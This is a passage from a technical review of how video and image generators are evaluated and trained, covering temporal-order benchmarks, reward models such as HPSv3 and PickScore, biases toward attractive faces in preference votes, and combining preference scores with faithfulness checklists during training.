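Researchers test whether a model uses the order of events by building pairs of videos that show the same things in a different order. *Vinoground* (Zhang, Cai and Lee, 2024) applied the idea behind Winoground to 1,000 short videos with captions. One measure counts the pairs for which a model picks the right caption for both videos, and the other counts those for which it picks the right video for both captions. Guessing would solve one pair in four. People scored about 90%, and the best model at the time,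 GPT-4o, scored about 50%. Most other models did little better than chance. These scores are two years old, and later models may do much better on the same videos.

*TimeBlind* (2026) uses pairs of videos that show the same objects and background and differ only in one aspect of time. It tests models with the same questions about both videos and scores the answers in several ways. Suppose a man taps a box and then closes it in one video, and closes it and then taps it in the other. The two questions are whether he taps it first and whether he closes it first. A model that always answers "yes" gets half of the answers right, but it never gets both right for the same video, so it gets no credit when the scoring is by whole video or whole pair.

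The wording of a caption can by itself sway a model. *From Vision to Language* (2026) gave models a choice between a correct caption and a wrong one, first with the video and then without it. Without the video, a Qwen model scored 0.82 on captions with "before" and 0.42 on captions with "after", so the difference must have come from the text. A judge with this preference could give "he taps the box before he closes it" a higher score than "he closes the box after he taps it", although both describe the same video. People are slower with "below" than with "above", but in the model's case the wording changes the answer. Developers can check for this bias by running the judge without the video.

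#### Videos with something wrong

In other tests, people and models watch an altered video and say whether anything is wrong with it. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), five students noticed 97% of faults in time, such as reversed movement, shuffled frames and sudden cuts, and 93% of faults in space. The models were good at noticing faults in space but poor at noticing those in time. The paper attributes this to the models' architecture. The students' results show that the faults weren't too hard to see, but the models' training data or the number of frames they received could also be responsible. The students made a milder version of the same mistake when summarising the videos, sometimes describing an action that they expected but that the video didn't show.

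*What's the Catch?* (2026) found a similar gap. On samples of 72 videos from each of several datasets, people detected 75.0% to 91.7% of the faults, and no model got above 70% on any dataset. When asked where in the video the fault was, people scored 83.3% to 88.9% and no model got above 50%. In one example, each frame looked plausible by itself, but two had been swapped. A person found the swap, and all the models missed it.

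The gap in locating the fault is large on every dataset. The gap in detecting it may be small on the dataset people found hardest, where 75.0% is 54 of the 72 videos and 70% would be about 50. A difference of four videos could easily be due to chance.

A separate checklist question, such as "Does he tap the box before he closes it?", doesn't help a model that has not retained the order of the actions.

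### Agreement on generators and agreement on videos

*VBench* (2023), a widely used set of tests for video generators, scores aspects of a video separately, including the amount of movement, whether several requested objects appear, and their positions. *VBench-2.0* (2025) focuses on faithfulness in a broader sense. Like the original, it checks its scores against human judgments.

For each aspect, people compare videos from two generators and choose the better one. A generator's win ratio is the share of comparisons it wins, so 30 wins out of 40 gives 0.75. The researchers calculate a second win ratio from the automatic scores, then measure how closely the two ratios correlate across generators. *VBench* reports high correlations with people's preferences on every aspect.

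As with images, an automatic judge can rank generators well and still be wrong about individual videos. Suppose people prefer generator A's video in 60 of 100 comparisons, and the judge also prefers A's in 60. Both give A a win ratio of 0.60, but they could agree on as few as 20 of the 100 comparisons. If their choices were unrelated, they would agree on about 52.

A judge can also match people's ranking by luck when there are few generators. Four generators have 24 possible orders, so a judge that ranked them at random would match people's order perfectly once in 24 tries on average. A test that compares few generators on many aspects is therefore likely to include some high correlations by luck.

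Such a test can still be useful to developers for comparing generators. To filter out individual videos or train a generator, they need a judge that is right about each video, and they have to check that separately. They also need to know what each aspect measures. A high score for movement means that something in the video moves. It could be the camera, the trees or the man, and the prompt may not describe any of them moving.

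### Reward models for video

#### Separate scores

VideoReward, also known as VideoAlign, gives separate scores for visual quality, quality of movement and how well the video matches the text, because a video can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a video can move smoothly but leave out an action. According to the survey *Video Generation Models* (2026), VideoReward's developers trained it on a large set of people's preferences between videos from modern generators, using a formula that allows for ties.

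The formula turns two scores into the chances of each possible vote. If video A scores *a* and video B scores *b*, a common version is:

P(A wins) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + *θ*e^*b*)

P(B wins) = e^*b* / (e^*b* + *θ*e^*a*)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The constant *θ* is greater than 1 and controls how common ties are. If *θ* is 5, for example, two videos with equal scores tie two-thirds of the time, and each wins one-sixth of the time. If A scores three points higher, it wins 80% of the time, ties 19% and loses 1%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit people's votes.

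Allowing ties helps keep the scores separate. Suppose the man taps the box twice and closes it in both videos, but one video is sharper. The right answer on faithfulness is a tie, and the model learns to give both videos about the same score. If people had to pick a winner, they would probably pick the sharper video, and the model would learn that sharpness is part of faithfulness.

Separate labels don't guarantee separate scores, though. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes how the video generator's developers trained VideoAlign further on their own labelled videos. They used greyscale videos for the movement score because the model preferred certain colours, but kept colour for the score that compares the video with the text, since a prompt may ask for a red box. Their visual quality score came from HPSv3, a reward model that also responds to how well the picture matches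 the text.

#### Videos that stop moving

The LongCat-Video report also gives direct evidence that a reward can reduce movement. When the developers trained the generator on HPSv3 alone, its videos tended to become static. Adding the movement reward counteracted this and still let them use HPSv3 to improve the picture. The report illustrates the effect with example videos, so the loss of movement is clearer than its extent.

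A likely reason is that movement gives a generator more chances to make visible mistakes, such as blurred hands or bent limbs. A video of a man standing still beside a box can look perfect in every frame. If the reward mainly reflects how good the frames look, the generator earns a higher reward by leaving out the taps.

Video generators can leave subjects still even without reward training, and training on a reward can add the missing actions. *CoRe* (2026), a method that updates the reward model while the generator trains, shows examples in which the original generator drew a horse or a boat but left it still. After training with CoRe, the horse moved its head and the boat moved along. In other examples, CoRe corrected videos that had left out one of two requested objects or ignored their arrangement. These are four selected prompts, but they match the gains that CoRe reports on *VBench*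 for movement, multiple objects and positions.

#### Confident movement in the wrong direction

A video with more movement can still show the wrong action. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a generator to make videos of a figure solving a maze, and had the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL judge whether each video showed the maze being solved. The generator learned to make figures that moved smoothly along the wrong path, and Qwen2.5-VL gave these videos high scores.

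A movement reward like LongCat-Video's wouldn't have helped, because the movement looked good. The developers instead used a program to compare the figure's path with a correct one. When they rewarded only reaching the goal, the figure took long detours, because every successful route earned the same score. Giving partial credit for the path, with a bonus for a complete solution, worked better. Most prompts, unlike a maze, don't have a correct path that a program can check. To check the video of the man and the box, for example, a program would first have to recognise a tap.

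#### Limiting the damage

*SHIFT* (2026) describes reward hacking as especially severe in video, because a lot can vary from frame to frame and the reward gives little guidance. The remedies it lists include penalising the generator for moving too far from its original behaviour, scoring each video relative to others from the same batch, and updating the reward model as the generator changes.

*SoliReward* (2025) trains a reward model on yes-or-no ratings of single videos, which are cheaper and less noisy than comparisons between two. The developers can then pair a good video for one prompt with a bad video for another, so that the model learns what good videos have in common. The training formula also includes ties, to reduce reward hacking. The model produces a single score, so it can't show whether a video lost points for a missing tap or a blurred hand.

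Keeping a generator close to its original behaviour preserves only what it could already do. If its videos showed the horse standing still before training, a strong penalty for changing the generator will tend to keep the horse still.

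## What preference votes and reward models reward

HPSv3, the reward model whose scores led LongCat-Video's generator to make static clips, learned from people's votes on still images. Training condenses many such votes into one score, which good lighting raises and an unwanted spoon lowers. How much each changes the score depends on what the voters cared about and what they were instructed to consider.

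### From votes to a score

The training data consists of pairs of images made from the same prompt, each with a vote. To relate the model's scores to votes, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It is the formula for video votes without the allowance for ties. If image A scores *a* and image B scores *b*, then:

P(A wins) = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

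Equal scores give each image a 50% chance of winning. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of three points to 95%.

Training makes the votes that people actually cast as probable as possible, by reducing this loss:

loss = log(1 + e^−(winner's score − loser's score))

The loss is 0.13 if the model scored the winner two points above the loser, and 2.13 if it scored the winner two points below. Each update raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and the votes the model predicted worst have the largest effect.

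Published reward models describe their losses in different ways, but *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) shows that several of these losses reduce to this one when a pair has a clear winner. The HPSv3 model adds a refinement by predicting both an average and a spread for each score, so it can represent uncertainty about difficult pairs. This raised accuracy on HPSv3's own test votes only from 76.3% to 76.9%.

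The formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. If every image for one prompt scored five points higher, the scores would fit the votes equally well, so the votes alone don't make scores comparable between prompts, such as one for a portrait and one for a landscape.

### What a missed requirement costs

Suppose voters compare two images made for the prompt "two red cups left of a plate, with no spoon". The first meets every requirement but looks flat. The second has beautiful light but includes a spoon beside the plate. If the light adds 1.0 to voters' liking and the spoon subtracts 0.3, the second image leads by 0.7 and wins 1 / (1 + e^−0.7), or 67%, of the votes.

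A reward model that fits these votes will give the image with the spoon a higher score. If the data also includes pairs that differ only in the spoon, the model can learn how much the spoon alone lowers the score. The faithful image wins 57% of those votes, which corresponds to a score lead of 0.3. The model has then correctly learned that voters consider the spoon a minor mistake. Even with three mistakes of that size, the image with better light would win slightly more than half the votes.

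These numbers are invented, and real pairs rarely differ in just one respect. If spoons mostly appear in elaborate, good-looking table scenes, the model may even score an image higher for including the spoon. Elfatairy and colleagues found that reward scores also reflect negation poorly, so a forbidden spoon may lower the score less than a missing cup does.

### What the voters were asked to do

For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) set up a website where people typed their own prompts and saw two images. Users chose one or declared a tie, and a new image then replaced the rejected one. According to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), the site told users to click the image they personally preferred. Users knew what they had wanted, but nobody asked them to check the image against the prompt.

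For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators and gave them a detailed instruction document. The annotators rated each image from 1 to 7 for its match with the text, its fidelity and its overall quality, and then ranked the images for each prompt. Fidelity means that things look as they should, so Spider-Man, for example, should have two legs. When the criteria conflict, the document ranks fidelity and harmlessness above the match with the text for most tasks. It makes an exception for an image that clearly matches better and is only slightly worse in other ways.

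HPD is the series of datasets behind the HPS models. In the guideline for its third version, annotators are told to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities, and not to "only consider the text and image correlation". The match with the prompt still counted, since Ma and colleagues list it among the annotators' criteria.

| Votes | Who voted | What they were to choose | Comparisons | Reward model |
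|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic | People who wrote the prompts | The image they personally preferred | about 584,000 for training | PickScore, based on CLIP |
| ImageReward | Hired annotators | The best image, usually with fidelity above the match | about 137,000 | ImageReward, based on BLIP |
| HPDv3 | Screened annotators, 9 to 19 per pair, plus Midjourney users | The preferred image, on several qualities together | about 1.17 million | HPSv3, based on Qwen2-VL |

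None of the three sets of instructions makes faithfulness the main criterion. They also seem to have produced somewhat different votes. Ma and colleagues trained the same kind of model separately on each dataset. The one trained on Pick-a-Pic predicted 70.6% of Pick-a-Pic's test votes but only 61.0% of ImageReward's, while the one trained on ImageReward predicted 64.4% and 65.5%, respectively. The prompts and images differed too, so the instructions can't account for the whole gap.

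#### Noisy votes and discarded votes

People often disagree about which image is better. Xu and colleagues found that two annotators chose the same image in 65.3% of pairs. PickScore scored 70.5% at predicting the votes in Pick-a-Pic's test set, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guesses. Random guesses score above 50% because some cases involving ties earn half a point. Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's result superhuman, but the experts were their friends and colleagues, who didn't know what the users had in mind. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore often chose a prettier image than plain CLIP did, sometimes one that matched the prompt less closely.

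For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues filtered out disagreement. Annotators had to agree with a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs before they could take part. The developers then trained only on annotated pairs where confidence in the winner reached about 95%.

This filter reduces noise, but it could also remove the most useful evidence about faithfulness. Voters in the spoon example split two to one, so that pair would never reach the training set. People probably disagree more when one image is more faithful and the other more attractive than when one image is better in every way. HPSv3 was also trained on some votes from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and Midjourney, which would have added back some pairs of this kind.

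### How the rating format changes the result

The format of the question can change which generator scores higher, even when all raters are judging faithfulness. Suppose generator A meets nine of ten requirements in every image, while generator B meets all ten in 70% of its images and only five in the rest. If raters check requirements one by one, A wins with an average of 90% to B's 85%. If they pass or fail whole images, B wins 70% to 0%. If they compare the images side by side, B wins 70% of the votes.

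*Gecko*, a set of prompts and human ratings, includes several rating formats. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (2024) concludes that results from a single format can be misleading about which generator or automatic judge is better. To rank generators consistently, it recommends using a broad set of prompts, or prompts that people have found to give reliable ratings.

The voting format also affects the quality of votes. While testing their website, Kirstain and colleagues tried showing users four images without allowing ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties allowed. The last format produced the most agreement between raters and kept users most engaged. Kirstain and colleagues also trained PickScore to give tied images equal chances of winning.

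### Live votes against itemised checks

Arena applies the same idea to whole generators, turning users' votes into a score for each one. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues compared this public ranking with a checklist of questions drawn from each prompt. They hand-picked 310 prompts from requests Arena users made between January and March 2026, favouring the longest and those that produced the most questions. The vision-language model Gemini 3 Flash then answered the questions for images from 11 generators.

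To check Gemini as the judge, one person answered 1,810 questions about 100 other images, and Gemini gave the same answer to 93.0% of them. A single older generator made those images from prompts with about 18 questions each, so Gemini may be less accurate on the benchmark's longer prompts.

| Generator | Checks passed | Place by checks | Place by votes among the 11 | Public Arena rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
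| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 85.5% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Grok Imagine | 84.9% | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 79.6% | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Recraft V4 | 78.7% | 4 | 10 | 29 |
| Wan 2.6 | 76.8% | 5 | 7 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 76.8% | 6 | 4 | 14 |
| GPT Image 1 | 72.2% | 7 | 9 | 27 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 68.0% | 8 | 6 | 17 |
| Imagen 4 | 65.9% | 9 | 8 | 22 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 60.9% | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Ideogram 3 | 52.3% | 11 | 11 | 42 |

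Recraft V4 ranks 29th in Arena's votes but came fourth on faithfulness, while HunyuanImage 3.0 ranks 15th in the votes and came tenth on faithfulness. Recraft scored nearly 18 percentage points higher on the checklist. The judge's 7% error rate is too low to explain that gap, even if every error favoured Recraft. Ban and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that people sometimes put aesthetics above the details of a prompt.

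The two rankings agree more than these examples suggest. They have the same top three and the same generator in last place, and their rank correlation is about 0.64. With only 11 generators, the data are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.9. Leaving out just Recraft raises the measured correlation to 0.77.

The prompts also differ, since Arena's users vote on requests of all kinds and the checklist covers only the most demanding ones. When Ban and colleagues ran the same judge on two older tests with shorter prompts, Recraft came sixth and eighth, closer to its tenth place by votes. Scores on those tests are so high that small differences can change the order. Still, Recraft may be unusually good at long prompts, which would raise its place on the checklist regardless of how much voters care about faithfulness.

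A difference in rank can also make a difference in votes look larger than it is. HunyuanImage's Arena score is 1,151 and Recraft's is 1,109, so on the usual scale for such ratings, voters would choose HunyuanImage's picture over Recraft's about 56% of the time. Voters still mildly prefer HunyuanImage, even though it failed nearly twice as many checks on the hard prompts.

### Prompts that ask for something unattractive

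It is hard to tell from votes on ordinary prompts whether people prefer an image because they like it or because it matches the prompt, since people usually ask for things they expect to like. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, separated the two by asking for images that most people would find unattractive. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a vision-language model add two to four undesirable qualities to each, such as bad lighting or smudged detail. Generators made one image from the original caption and one from the altered prompt. Reward models scored both images against the altered prompt, so the unattractive image should usually have won.

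To check whether the generators had succeeded, the researchers had a large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judge which image followed the altered prompt better, and they dropped the pairs it called ties. Its judgments agreed well with human ratings, with a weighted kappa (which penalises large disagreements more than small ones) of 0.80.

| Scorer | Trained on preference votes? | Picked the matching image |
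|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | No | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| HPS | Yes | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

The two older image-text matching models, CLIP-L and BLIP-L, did better than every reward model, so Guo and colleagues attribute the reward models' errors to preference training rather than to difficult prompts. HPSv3 is the newest reward model in the table and the best of them at predicting votes in HPD, yet it did worse than chance.

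Judging from the paper's other statistics, the unattractive image was the right answer in nearly every pair. A scorer that always chose it would have scored nearly 100%, so CLIP-L's 91% could partly reflect a general bias towards such images. The paper also reports the area under the ROC curve, which a constant bias doesn't affect and for which 0.5 is chance. CLIP-L scored 0.81 and HPSv3 0.39, which supports the same conclusion, but these values are imprecise because few pairs had the opposite answer.

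The comparison is also less direct for HPSv3. PickScore and several other reward models started from versions of CLIP or BLIP, but HPSv3 started from Qwen2-VL, which Guo and colleagues didn't test without preference training.

#### Sad, angry and frightened faces

In a second test, Guo and colleagues generated pictures of happy people, then used an image editor to change only the emotion, making the same people look angry, fearful or sad. The reward models scored both versions against a prompt that asked for the negative emotion. Choosing between them at random would be right half the time.

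| Scorer | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 scored the happy face higher in four out of five pairs. All the unhappy faces were edited images, so slight damage from the editing could have lowered their scores. But an image with the right expression and small defects still matches the prompt better than a clean image with the wrong expression.

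#### Photographs and paintings

Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or other unconventional qualities. For each photograph, a generator made a clean image of the same content from a caption that left out the style. Given a caption that asked for the style, HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.9 points higher than the photograph on average. The gap was 13.2 points for imitations of damaged film.

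Under the basic Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 5.9 points means winning 99.7% of votes. The actual share would probably be far lower. HPSv3 allows for uncertainty in its scores, and its gaps may be exaggerated because it learned largely from pairs on which people nearly all agreed. Even so, the lead is clearly in the wrong direction for a score meant to take the prompt into account.

About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, lower than most modern generators score on its leaderboard. This comparison is weaker evidence because the paintings and the generated images had different prompts, and the training formula doesn't ensure that scores for different prompts are on the same scale.

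### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues looked for a similar bias in both people and reward models. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, though two of the four were photographs of real people. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality", and others by their aesthetic preference. Afterwards, the participants rated how attractive each face was.

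Between the two real photographs, people tended to rank the more attractive face higher, even when the question was about image quality. Because both photographs were real, a difference between real and generated images couldn't explain this. The tendency was stronger when the question was about aesthetics, which is direct evidence that instructions change what people vote for, though the difference was only moderately reliable. People rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so ranking a face highly could also have led them to rate it as more attractive.

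The researchers then simulated a leaderboard from these votes. When the generated faces were much more attractive than the real ones, they finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning two votes in three. When the real faces were somewhat more attractive, they finished about 12 points ahead. Mannering and colleagues chose the faces to create these contrasts, so the simulation shows that attractiveness could distort a leaderboard, but it doesn't measure how inaccurate Arena's ranking is.

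#### Changing one feature at a time

To test the reward models, the researchers took 100 face images and edited 40 features, such as hair colour, nose shape and general attractiveness. They used four random strengths for each feature, which gave 16,000 images, and had the models score each image against the caption "a photo of a face". They then calculated how closely the strength of each edit correlated with the score.

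Of the 40 features, attractiveness correlated most strongly with scores from four of the five reward models: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. For ImageReward it ranked fourth, at 0.30. It wasn't among the five strongest features for CLIP or for an aesthetic score not trained on preference votes.

More detailed captions weakened the correlation but removed it only for ImageReward. Mannering and colleagues suggest that ImageReward's annotator instructions may be the reason, because they put less weight on personal taste than the instructions for the other models. Rating each image before ranking it may also have made annotators look more carefully. This remains a guess because there are so few reward models, and they also differ in their data and design.

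Editing a face to make it more attractive could also change its age, skin texture or sharpness, so the researchers scored unedited photographs with HPSv3 too. The scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness labels in each of two collections, which is weaker but doesn't depend on the editing.

#### When the score overrides the prompt

A bias towards attractive faces is relatively harmless when the prompt doesn't mention attractiveness. Mannering and colleagues tested a prompt that does, "a photo of an unattractive face". They used ReNO, which leaves the generator unchanged but repeatedly adjusts its initial random noise to raise the reward score. The reward model, HPSv2.1, took the prompt into account.

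After 20 adjustments, the average attractiveness of faces from the generator PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their score from the reward model HPSv2.1 rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though the images did the opposite of what the prompt asked. The effect was smaller for SDXL-Turbo, whose faces went from 0.49 to 0.69 in attractiveness. The program that estimated attractiveness agreed with human labels on only 81% of test photographs, but measurement error is unlikely to explain a change as large as PixArt-α's.

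The researchers removed much of the bias by estimating each face's attractiveness and adjusting its score accordingly. For images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. The prompts in that test didn't mention attractiveness. A prompt that asks for an attractive or unattractive face would need a different adjustment, because attractiveness is then part of what the image should match.

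### The case for predicting average taste

Developers built these reward models to predict which images people like, and the models do this fairly well. When Ma and colleagues compared rankings of generators, HPSv3's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with people's, while CLIP's had a correlation of 0.30. Guo and colleagues agree that the models work as intended, but object to the aim of predicting which images people like.

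A reasonable case for the aim is that someone who asks for "a portrait of a woman" probably wants good lighting and a pleasant expression, and a default that suits most people saves them from having to say so. Guo and colleagues consider the objection that their unattractive images are simply bad ones. They reply that only one quality they tested, low clarity, could count as a technical fault, and that photographers use even blur on purpose. They add that following unusual requests needn't make ordinary images worse, since some commercial generators handle both kinds of request.

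I think the case for defaulting to a pleasing image is strong when the prompt leaves the choice open, but weak when the prompt specifies what to show. Most people who ask for an angry face would presumably vote for the angry one, so a score that favours a smiling face predicts their preference poorly, even setting aside whether the image matches the prompt.

HPSv3's preference for the smiling face may still be a good prediction of its training votes. HPDv3's annotators judged images for other people's prompts and were told to consider more than whether the image matched the text, so some of them may well have chosen the smiling face. PickScore learned from people judging images for their own prompts, which might help explain why it picked the matching but unattractive image 85% of the time and HPSv3 only 38%. The two models differ in many other ways, so only a controlled comparison could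 confirm this.

### Vision-language models as preference judges

A developer can show a vision-language model two images and ask which is better, instead of training a separate reward model. The question can state what "better" means. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that uses such criteria, with 3,725 pairs of outputs covering images, video, text and other media. For each pair, the model being tested is given a written criterion and must choose the output that people preferred under it, or declare a tie.

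The best general-purpose model in their comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 66.5% of the time. A model the researchers trained got 65.4%, or 73.7% when they left out ties. These figures cover nine kinds of task and come from models that are now well out of date, so they don't show how well current models judge images. The format is useful for judging faithfulness, because whoever writes the criterion can tell the judge to ignore beauty, which isn't possible with a fixed reward model.

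*Multimodal RewardBench 2*, another preference benchmark, has a rubric that covers faithfulness, text rendering and overall image quality. Ban and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash use this rubric to compare images from differently trained versions of one generator. Gemini judged each pair twice, with the image order reversed the second time, because such judges can favour whichever image comes first.

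People then cast 1,899 votes on pairs from six of these comparisons without seeing Gemini's verdicts. In all six, they favoured the same version of the generator as Gemini did, by margins from 55.9% to 95.5%. Like VBench's win ratios, this shows agreement about which generator is better, but not whether people and Gemini agreed on individual pairs. A single verdict on both faithfulness and quality also has the same weakness as a preference vote, because it doesn't separate the two.

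In Guo and colleagues' test with unattractive prompts, GPT-5 picked the matching image 85.3% of the time, about as often as PickScore and far more often than HPSv3. The researchers counted ties as choices of the attractive image, so some of GPT-5's errors were ties. But GPT-5 and the model that set the correct answers are both large vision-language models, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

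## Training image generators on preference scores

The reward model HPSv3 is biased towards smiling faces, so a generator trained on its scores may learn to draw smiles where the prompt asks for anger. Training can also expose biases that nobody thought to test for.

### How a reward changes a generator

A generator turns random noise into an image over a series of steps. Many developers train generators with a method called group relative policy optimisation, or a close variant. One round goes as follows:

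1. The generator makes several images for the same prompt. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues made 24 images for each of 48 prompts.
2. A reward model scores every image.
3. A program compares each score with the average for that prompt.
4. An update makes images like those above the average more likely, and images like those below it less likely.

The strength of the push depends on the image's advantage:

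advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

A requirement can affect training only if some images in a group meet it and others don't, and the reward scores that difference. Suppose the prompt asks for two red cups and no spoon, and four images differ only in their light and in whether there is a spoon. One reward gives two points for good light and none for the presence or absence of a spoon. Another also adds 0.4 points for a spoon, because it was trained on votes from people who liked a fully laid table.

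| Image | Score ignoring spoons | Advantage | Score with 0.4 for a spoon | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat light, no spoon | 6.0 | −1.00 | 6.0 | −1.18 |
| Good light, no spoon | 8.0 | +1.00 | 8.0 | +0.78 |
| Flat light, spoon | 6.0 | −1.00 | 6.4 | −0.78 |
| Good light, spoon | 8.0 | +1.00 | 8.4 | +1.18 |

With the reward that ignores spoons, images with a spoon and images without one both have an average advantage of zero, so training improves the light but doesn't change how often spoons appear. With the other reward, images with a spoon average +0.20 and images without one average −0.20, so spoons become more common.

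The push towards spoons also grows during training. Once every image has good light, the only scores left are 8.0 and 8.4, and the advantages become −1 and +1. The 0.4 bonus then has as much influence as the two points for light had at the start. This may help explain why some faults appear only late in training. In their October 2026 study of combined rewards, Ban and colleagues instead divided by the spread across a whole batch of prompts, which should weaken the effect.

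Even a reward that penalises spoons has no effect if all 24 images contain one, because every score falls by the same amount. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, describe a partial remedy, which was to keep only the training prompts whose best and worst images had clearly different scores.

### One reward at a time

In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban and colleagues trained separate versions of the generator SD3.5-Medium, each on one reward, using 10,000 prompts from Arena users, and tested each version on 1,000 other prompts. After 1,000 steps, training on HPSv3 raised the HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered the checklist score for faithfulness by about 14%. Training on the checklist raised the checklist score by 8% but did not raise the HPSv3 or PickScore scores.

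It is hard to tell from the 33% how much more people would like the images, because the zero point of HPSv3's scores is arbitrary. The 14% is easier to interpret because a checklist score of zero means that an image fails every check. Although training on HPSv3 raised the score, Gemini 3 Flash preferred the new images to the original generator's only 32.9% of the time.

Other runs had milder effects. With the generator FLUX.1-dev, training on PickScore lowered the checklist score by only 1.1%, and training on the checklist lowered PickScore by 2.5%.

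Training on HPSv3 can also lower one measure of faithfulness while raising another. *AutoRubric-T2I* reports SD3.5-Medium's scores on the short prompts of two tests of how well images follow their prompts. Training on HPSv3 reduced the UniGenBench++ score from 61.0 to 58.8 but raised the TIIF score from 65.3 to 68.8. About half of the TIIF gain came from better rendering of written words, and misspelled words are easy for voters to notice.

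### Combining a preference score with a checklist

The obvious way to train on two rewards is to add them up. But if a preference score varies by two points within a group and the checklist score by only 0.1, the preference score will decide nearly everything. Ban and colleagues therefore normalised each reward separately before adding:

*A*ₖ = (*r*ₖ − *μ*ₖ) / (*σ*ₖ + *ε*)

*A* = *w*₁*A*₁ + *w*₂*A*₂

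Here *r*ₖ is the image's score from reward *k*, and *μ*ₖ and *σ*ₖ are the average and standard deviation of that reward within the group. The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ were both 1.

Training FLUX.1-dev on PickScore and the checklist combined in this way raised its PickScore by 3.5% and its checklist score by 10.5%. Training on the checklist alone raised the checklist score by 6.8%. With SD3.5-Medium, Gemini preferred the generator trained on the combination to the original 60.9% of the time, and people preferred it in 55.9% of 760 votes. A version trained on four preference-based rewards won only 38.2% of Gemini's comparisons with the original, so adding more preference scores did not make up for the missing checklist.

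It is less clear that separate normalisation was responsible. Ban and colleagues also trained SD3.5-Medium on a plain sum of the same two rewards. Separate normalisation won 51.3% of the overall comparisons, but the plain sum won 57.2% of those on faithfulness. The faithfulness figure is rough, because the researchers extracted it from the judge's written reasons with a keyword search that left 30–40% of the judgments unclassified. Still, the evidence for using both rewards is much stronger than that for normalising them separately.

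### The October 2026 Arena study

Ban and colleagues then tried a similar approach on a larger scale. They trained a preference model on about 5 million Arena votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. They used this model to train FLUX.2-dev, a generator with 32 billion parameters, and repeated the runs with PickScore instead. Their presence checklist had about 18 questions per prompt about whether the image showed what the user had requested.

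Gemini 3.5 Flash compared each trained version with the original generator on 1,000 prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged the same images. The table shows how often each judge preferred the trained version, so 50% means no improvement.

| Rewards used in training | Gemini, Arena votes | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena votes | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% | 41.7% | 51.7% |
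| Presence checklist only | 36.6% | 36.6% | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| Preference and presence | 58.9% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 53.7% |
| Preference, presence and absence | 64.2% | 58.1% | 56.1% | 61.1% |
| The same three with a veto | 63.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 58.5% |
| Average of the last two versions | 66.0% | 62.6% | 57.2% | 62.3% |

The run with only a presence checklist used no preference model, so its figures repeat. Each percentage is uncertain by two or three points.

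The preference reward did not work by itself, even with five million votes. As training continued, Gemini chose the original generator's images more and more often for faithfulness, though the trained version did about as well on looks. Training with the checklist alone did worse, losing nearly two in three comparisons. The resulting images looked washed out and sometimes lacked the requested scenery or style. The generator trained with both rewards beat the original in all four columns.

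More votes did help once the checklists were in place. With preference, presence and absence rewards, the win rate rose from 53.7% when the preference model learned from 10,000 votes to 64.2% when it learned from the full set. Even with 10,000 votes, combining the three rewards did at least as well as training on preference alone with the full set.

These win rates are probably a little too high because the researchers reported the best of five saved versions from each run, chosen on the same 1,000 prompts. They also ran each experiment with only one random seed. On 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2, which were not used to choose the versions, training on preference alone gave a win rate of 52.7%, training on preference and presence gave 55.6%, and the final averaged version reached 60.1%.

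#### A reward for what is absent

An image may get full marks on a presence checklist even if it contains things nobody requested. Ban and colleagues therefore had a language model write a second checklist, with about 26,000 questions across the 10,000 training prompts. The questions cover explicit prohibitions, plain backgrounds and required styles. For strict prompts, they also cover any prominent object or decoration that the user did not request.

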